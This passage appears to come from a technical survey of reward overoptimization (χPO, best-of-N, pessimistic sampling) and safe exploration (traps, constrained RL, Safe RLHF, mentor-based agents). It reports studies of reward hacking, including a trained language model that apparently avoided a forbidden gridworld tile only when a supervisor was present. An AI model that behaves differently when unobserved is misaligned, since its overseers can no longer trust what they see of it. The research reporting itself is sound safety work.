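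Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built pessimism into direct preference optimization. Their method, χ²-preference optimization or χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function $\phi$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

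They also clip the difference between the two terms. The derivation follows DPO's, but starts from an objective with both a χ² and a KL penalty. The KL term keeps every response's probability above zero. With a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from the density ratios.

The extra $z$ penalizes large density ratios more heavily. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 9. For ratios well below one, $\phi$ is almost the same as the logarithm, so χPO does little to correct DPO's tendency to make both responses in a pair less likely.

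Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ comparisons, χPO's regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ limits the range of rewards that the candidate policies imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears. In an example they constructed, DPO's regret shrinks only as $1/\log n$ however one sets $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Constants aside, a million comparisons bring these to 0.07 and 0.001.

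The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidates include the optimal policy for the combined penalty, which is a form of realizability. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards span five points, so the bound is barely informative at realistic sample sizes. The best $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which nobody knows in advance. Like DPO's loss, this one is computed only on responses in the dataset. The proof controls all other responses by assuming that every candidate policy implies rewards within the range $V$, which developers can't easily enforce on a large network.

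If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, coverage of one good policy is no longer enough. Huang and colleagues describe two possible worlds with different preferences in which the data cover a von Neumann winner well, yet every algorithm has a substantial error in at least one of them, however much data it has.

They tested χPO by training Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts using about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries against reference summaries, and the table gives the percentage of these judgments each method won, averaged over three runs.

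| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. But χPO degrades much less than DPO when developers train too long or set the penalty too low. The method in the experiment also differed from the one in the theorem. For numerical stability, the researchers used a more general $\phi$ with two extra parameters, which they tuned. The settings they report replace $z$ with $z^{1.25}$ or $z^2$, a stronger penalty than χ². DPO had no comparable parameters to tune.

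### How many samples to draw

Huang also led a study of best-of-N sampling, which is easier to analyse because no training takes place. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and compare the chosen response with that of a good policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, the regret is at most

$$\frac{C(\pi^*)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

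The first term falls as $N$ grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because best-of-N can make a response up to $N$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, so its coverage can be as bad as $N$. Suppose the reward model is wrong about only one draw in a thousand, but gives that bad response the top score. Best-of-10 returns a bad response 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-5,000 over 99%.

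The best $N$ is about $(C(\pi^*)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $(C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C(\pi^*) = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 draws and a regret of about 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, which is about 0.03 here. Best-of-N reaches this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$ is close to the average, as it is for questions with right and wrong answers. If the base policy is right 5% of the time, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them exactly 20 times as likely, so the average and the maximum are both 20.

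For other cases they propose InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The algorithm draws $N$ responses and uses their scores to find the cut-off $\lambda$ at which the probabilities sum to one. It then goes through candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$, and returns the first it accepts.

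If the base policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. The algorithm always accepts a response that scores 1, accepts one that scores 0.9 half the time, and rejects everything below 0.8. No response becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, so the one-in-a-thousand bad response appears at most 1% of the time, even after a million draws. The average score is 0.93, slightly higher than with best-of-10 and slightly lower than with a 0.1-quantilizer, both of which also limit the density ratio to ten.

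With the right $\beta$, the regret has the best possible order, and drawing more samples cannot raise it above the guaranteed level. The method needs somewhat more computation than best-of-N.

The experiments used base models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion, and questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (mathematics and chemistry). With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base model, InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than best-of-8,192 in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many differences were not statistically significant. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for it but did not choose the best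 $N$ for best-of-$N$. All the tasks also had right and wrong answers, and the researchers' theory predicts little difference between the methods on such tasks.

### A reply in defence of best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N looked worse than it is because the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, used the wrong measure. They reason that people only compare responses, so a numerical true reward may not mean much. If performance is measured by win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats an ordinary one from the base policy, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They add that best-of-N also mostly matched or beat the χ² method in the earlier experiments, on either quality or computation.

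The two results don't conflict, because the proof against best-of-N uses rare responses that have a large effect on average reward but barely affect a win rate. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one each as one loss. It is therefore a reasonable measure of chat quality, but a poor measure of the rare, severe harms that motivated quantilizers.

Best-of-N's win rate still falls when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore draw $N$ responses and return a random one from the top $1/M$ fraction by proxy reward. As $N$ grows, this becomes Taylor's quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. They derive it as the exact optimum for a penalty on density ratios above $M$, and prove that its guarantee does not worsen with $N$.

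### Correlated proxies and longer tasks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also reached the χ² penalty, starting from a definition of a reasonable proxy reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, they require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but a policy that maximizes it blocks the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

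On the base policy's behaviour, one can write the proxy, in standard deviations, as $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise this error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ on average. Let $G$ stand for a gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

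If the χ² divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 when the correlation is 0.8, but only 0.07 when the correlation is 0.5.

The inequality also holds for tasks with many steps, provided that the divergence compares how often the policies visit each situation and what they do there. Comparing only their actions within each situation is not enough. For example, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

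Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty with five random seeds. In the RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
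| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions |

Any penalty was far better than none. In RLHF, the χ² penalty beat the KL penalty by less than the variation between random seeds. Penalizing unusual situations brought a larger improvement. This penalty makes no difference for a chatbot that answers once, but it could matter for an agent. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an extra network to estimate it. They also report each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which developers do not have.

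### Finding the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the point where overoptimization begins. Its main theorem gives conditions under which the average true reward has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this threshold from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

The theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.63 for best-of-3, 0.30 for best-of-30, about 0.90 for best-of-1,000, and almost 0 for best-of-100,000. A search for the best N that stopped at the first peak would miss the higher one. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward rises and then falls as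 the proxy score increases.

In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to a prompt, and the researchers made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. Soft best-of-N, which chooses at random but favours responses with high proxy scores, earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxy models on a larger reward model's preferences. Tuning soft best-of-N recovered the peak true reward when overoptimization occurred, but the base policy was best when the proxy was misleading from the start. The method needs some true scores for calibration, for instance from a stronger but more expensive judge.

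### Learning when to distrust a score

A penalty on density ratios treats all departures from the base policy alike, including improvements. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls InferenceTimePessimism too conservative for this reason. Its "caution" method lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and its prediction error on a new response is the penalty. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also seeks a balance between optimism and pessimism.

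The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions, so the other two tasks, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mostly not mathematics), lay outside its training data. Each cell gives the peak accuracy in percent, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
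| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the unfamiliar tasks, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking response. This is good evidence that the reward model was misleading on those tasks, but weaker evidence that caution detects errors in general. Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. In the paper's example, the response that ranked lower with caution was wrong, long-winded and in the wrong format, while the one that ranked higher was short and followed the instructions.

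Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's features better but selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Predicting the features of a random network instead, a standard way to measure novelty, gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at $N = 512$, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features.

### From experiments to laboratories

These papers explain a known failure and offer remedies, but their experiments don't show that the remedies are used in real systems. The researchers ran the tests themselves, and the language models with reported sizes have at most about seven billion parameters. The papers' statements about practice concern the older methods. Huang and colleagues describe best-of-N as widely used in training frontier models, and Laidlaw and colleagues call the KL penalty the industry standard. Sriraman and Block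 expect best-of-N to remain dominant wherever developers can tune $N$.

Developers have other ways to reduce the same error. A better reward model lowers $\varepsilon$ directly. In the Phi-3-Mini experiments on GSM8K, replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest moved best-of-8,192 from a 5.6% loss to a 13.1% gain, while switching to InferenceTimePessimism helped by at most 6.5 percentage points, and not at all with the two strongest reward models. Fresh comparisons of the current model's responses improve coverage, though human labels are expensive. Automatic checks remove most of the error on tasks that have them. Developers can also get a simple form of pessimism by using the lowest score from several reward models, though this requires running all of them.

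The χ² methods are therefore most useful where developers have a fixed set of comparisons, a mediocre reward model and no automatic way to check answers. Tasks that involve advice, tact or judgments about harm often fit this description. However, apart from the summarization experiments and the RLHF test, most of the language-model experiments used questions with known answers.

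## Safe exploration: constraints, known safe policies and traps

A system that learns by trial and error can do permanent damage in a single trial, even if its reward is perfectly accurate. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without such damage. No algorithm can solve it in general, so every method relies on some assumption about the world.

### Why trial and error can't find the traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. An agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it enters a trap, a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In a mirrored world, *b* earns the reward and *a* leads to the trap.

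Suppose the agent knows that it is in one of these two worlds, but not which one. It takes *a* first with probability $p$. In the original world it falls into the trap at once with probability $1-p$, and in the mirrored world with probability $p$. In either world, an agent that falls into the trap at once loses about $T$ units of reward over $T$ rounds. The expected regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to at least about $T$, so one of them is at least about $T/2$. In a bandit problem the agent would lose one unit by the same mistake and could correct it in the next round. Kosoy concludes that an agent can overcome the problem only with prior knowledge of its environment.

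Replacing sublinear regret with a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, does not make exploration safe. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the same position. This standard is lenient enough that an agent in a trap meets it. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that in a dangerous world such an agent will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated.

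The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it has tried one ten times and never does so again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever after an eleventh attempt. The agent behaves suboptimally in that world, which contradicts the guarantee. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The only other possibility is that the agent loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitation.

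The theorem assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever. It does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that rule out no computable world in advance. People do not explore like this. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height, but never tried it. A Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected reward can also decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable.

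### Resets, budgets and smooth dangers

Most theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, or that the environment resets after each episode. With resets, a trap affects only the rest of the episode. As Kosoy points out, algorithms designed for this setting eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that a false assumption of this kind is unusually dangerous. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse, while one that assumes no mistake is catastrophic may cause a catastrophe.

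Conservative bandits assume a known safe policy instead. The learner has a default option with a known reward, and its total reward must never fall below some fraction, say 90%, of what the default would have given. If the default gives 1 per round and a new option might give nothing, the learner can try the new option once after nine safe rounds. This suits a company that wants to test new web pages without losing much revenue. But it works only because a bad round loses a limited amount and later rounds can make up for it, neither of which is true of a trap.

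SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning systems by experiment, assumes that danger changes gradually. Suppose a boiler's pressure at 60 degrees is 10 units below the limit, and each extra degree adds at most 2 units. Every temperature up to 65 degrees is then safe. If the operator tries 65 degrees and finds a margin of 6 units, everything up to 68 degrees is safe too. The safe region grows this way until the margin runs out. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin. The method needs a safe starting point and can't cross a dangerous region to reach a better one. It also fails if danger rises suddenly, for example if a valve bursts without warning at 63 degrees.

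*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes an agent that uses analogies between situations to expand its set of known safe actions, but only where this helps it reach its goal. In two simulated domains, agents restricted to that set never reached a dangerous state. In one of those domains, a platform game, a standard exploration algorithm often reached dangerous states.

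### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent costs as well as rewards. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, such as the number of collisions. The designers choose a limit $d$, and the agent must solve

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Neural networks are easier to train on a single objective, so researchers usually introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ that acts as a price on excess cost:

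$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big].$$

This has the same solution as the original problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, the inner minimum is minus infinity, because $\lambda$ can grow without bound. If a policy respects the limit, the minimum is at least $J_r(\pi)$, and $\lambda = 0$ achieves it. The outer maximization therefore picks the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

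$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose a delivery robot that drives at speed $v$ earns a reward of $v$ and has an expected collision cost of $v^2/20$, which must not exceed 0.8. The best speed for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is $10/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the robot drives at speed 10 and its cost is 5, so the multiplier rises. At $\lambda = 5$ it drives at speed 2 and its cost is 0.2, so the multiplier falls. The two settle at $\lambda = 2.5$ and a speed of 4, where the cost equals the limit of 0.8.

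Designers can state how much harm they will accept instead of guessing the right penalty. But the multiplier is adjusted after violations happen, so the final policy may respect a limit that the agent broke many times during training. The limit also applies to an average, which a rare catastrophe may barely affect. Some algorithms are guaranteed to satisfy constraints that are initially unknown. The two that Plaut and colleagues consider closest to their own work assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, observes the costs and gets periodic resets.

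### From gridworlds to simulated robots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which tried to turn worries about AI into practical research projects, made safe exploration one of its topics. It noted that engineers often hard-code a safeguard, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb when it is too close to the ground. This works if they can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. The paper also argued that a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The paper also suggested a suite of toy environments with varied pitfalls.

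DeepMind researchers built such a suite a year later. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues presented small grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time, usually loses a point per step and often gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that represents what the designers want. Two of the environments bear directly on later work:

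- In Island Navigation, a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it. The robot can observe its distance from the water, and the designers want it to stay dry even while it is learning. Reward and performance are identical.
- In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing costs 30 points if a supervisor is present, as happens in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points every time.

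Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal on the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They ignored the information about distance to the water because they weren't designed to use it. They could learn from an otherwise fatal error only because the environment was reset afterward. In Absent Supervisor, both agents learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

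OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) moved the problem to simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation of safe exploration. It compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that used a Lagrange multiplier and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update to stay within the limit throughout training. The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1.

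| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier enforced the limit much better than CPO did, which contradicted an earlier paper that Achiam co-wrote. The multiplier also lost most of the reward, and its PPO version got no reward with a four-legged robot. None of the algorithms explored safely in the strict sense. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods of this type must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

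Ray and colleagues also answered the objection that constraints may only move the problem, since designers who can write a faulty reward function can write a faulty cost function too. They replied that a system could learn its costs from human judgments, just as it can learn its rewards. They expected learned constraints to carry over between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Both suites stayed in use, and *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested its method on Island Navigation and two Safety Gym tasks.

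### Safe RLHF

Four years after Safety Gym, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University applied this combination to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two responses is better overall. This is hard to answer when the more helpful response explains how to commit a crime. *Safe RLHF* instead asked separate questions about helpfulness and harm. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall judgment.

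The answers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they constrained the average instead:

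$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

They trained the model with PPO, kept a KL penalty, and updated the multiplier on a logarithmic scale so that it stayed positive. The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. Human annotators judged 53.08% of that model's responses to the paper's test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. In human comparisons, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness. These improvements can't all be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier that enforced the limit on harm, because each round also added new human judgments. From the second round onwards, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts on which it still failed and added them to the training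 data.

A comparison from the first round is better evidence about the multiplier itself. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Models were less safe at very low weights and less helpful at very high ones. GPT-4 judged even the models with intermediate weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier. In the delivery example, however, a fixed weight of 2.5 gives exactly the same speed as the constraint, so a finer search over fixed weights might have done as well. The main advantage of a multiplier is that it finds a suitable weight in one training run.

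Safe RLHF constrains only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still produce some harmful responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +90, the average is −3.06, which satisfies the stricter limit. The cost model is also a learned proxy, so a policy can exploit its errors, as it can with a reward model. In the last two rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

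The derivation of Safe RLHF starts from constrained decision processes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian, one of the Safety Gym baselines. Safe RLHF uses the mathematics of safe exploration to balance two goals, rather than to make exploration safe. A chatbot that writes something dangerous during training hasn't damaged anything, and the next prompt starts afresh.

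Other researchers have extended it in several directions:

- *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) brings the constraint to DPO.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also process images.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward and cost while it generates text. It also describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

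This is good evidence of influence on research, but it doesn't show that commercial developers train their models this way.

### Language models in the gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reused the gridworlds to test four language models, the newest of them from 2025, by presenting the grids as text. The prompts listed the available actions but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers. The table gives average scores. The maximum is about 45 for Island Navigation and about 40 for Absent Supervisor.

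| Model | Island Navigation | Absent Supervisor, observed reward | Absent Supervisor, hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

All four language models nearly solved Island Navigation without any training on it, whereas the 2017 agents entered the water more than 100 times before learning to avoid it. The models had already learned about dangers from text. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a similar example, in which buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. The models' training text may also have described Island Navigation itself, though the bare prompts were meant to make that less useful.

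The gap between observed reward and hidden score in Absent Supervisor is better evidence of ignorance than of a plan to misbehave unobserved, because nobody had told the models that one tile was forbidden. A model that reached the goal in seven steps and always crossed that tile would average 28 points of observed reward and 13 of hidden score, almost exactly GPT-5-mini's results. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present.

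Training made the problem worse. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, which had previously scored near the minimum and shown no such gap between the two rewards. After training, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A model that always crossed the tile could not average more than 35 points of observed reward, so this one must have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes. The 15-point gap implies that it crossed in nearly all unsupervised ones. It had apparently learned to avoid the tile only when supervised. These figures are approximate, and the researchers ran out of budget before training fully converged.

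Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to too little exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and training reinforced it before they discovered anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and neither a longer memory nor more detailed feedback on individual steps prevented it. A small bonus for randomness had little effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

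This explains the results on the island well. Most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they failed to distinguish it from the goal. Reaching either one ends the episode, and drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering for a long time. More exploration would have revealed the 50 points at the goal, but it would not have solved Absent Supervisor, because the agent never observes the hidden penalty. An agent that explored every path and then maximized its observed reward would still cross the tile whenever the supervisor was away.

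### Training in a sandbox, acting outside it

In 2019 Ray and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to move into the real world, because simulating interactions between people and AI would be too difficult. Developers of language models have mostly avoided real-world training. A model in training writes text for a reward model to score, or runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that developers can restore after each attempt. Engineers thus built the resets that theorists had assumed for convenience, which removed much of the practical demand for safe exploration algorithms.

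The assumption fails again when an agent works with real files, accounts and customers. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server and deletes a folder to see whether anything breaks. In a sandbox, a mistake ruins one episode, but on a company's server the folder may hold the only copy of its records. This can happen even if the agent's weights are fixed, because trying things out is part of how it does the task. Training may even have encouraged the habit, since experiments in a sandbox do no lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, however controlled their training was.

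Such an agent is still better off than the one in the mirrored worlds, which could learn only by acting. It can look inside the folder, read the documentation or test a command on a copy. Its operators can keep backups, which let them restore files but not undo sent emails or payments. They can also restrict its permissions to limit the harm its worst action could do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended the same approach for a quadcopter, which can experiment freely as long as it stays far enough from the ground for someone to rescue it.

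For the remaining irreversible actions, the agent can ask a human mentor first. The mentor can't approve every step, so the agent has to recognize which actions are risky. Learning theorists have studied how often it would need to ask.

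## Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

If one unsafe action is enough to cause a catastrophe, an agent that acts safely 99.9% of the time has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

Sublinear regret does not rule out catastrophe. Suppose an agent's average risk per step over a task of $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$. This average approaches zero as tasks get longer, but over 10,000 steps it is still 1%, which makes a catastrophe almost certain. The total risk over the task must approach zero, so the average risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$. Plaut and colleagues call this goal subconstant regret.

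An agent that learns only from its own actions can't achieve this, as the mirrored worlds show, so theorists give it a mentor. Because the mentor's time is scarce, they also want the agent to ask for help less often over time.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. This is a low standard of skill. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an adviser who picks options at random meets it.

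The agent divides time into intervals and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates.
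3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the mirrored worlds, the agent needs to delegate only once, because after the adviser acts, the agent can rule out the world in which that action is the trap.

Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, giving the agent an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. Regret grows at most as $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly as $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million rounds, that is about 100 delegations and a loss of 1% of the maximum reward. But these figures leave out a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the bound guarantees a loss below 1% only if the horizon exceeds about $10^{20}$ rounds.

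The agent can eventually do better than its adviser because it relies on the adviser to show which actions are safe, but works out for itself which safe action is best.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A short list of hypotheses is hard to justify for an open-ended task. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent ranks these world models by probability and selects the most probable ones until they account for a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

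A pessimistic agent of this kind rarely tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It asks the mentor for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case estimate by a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

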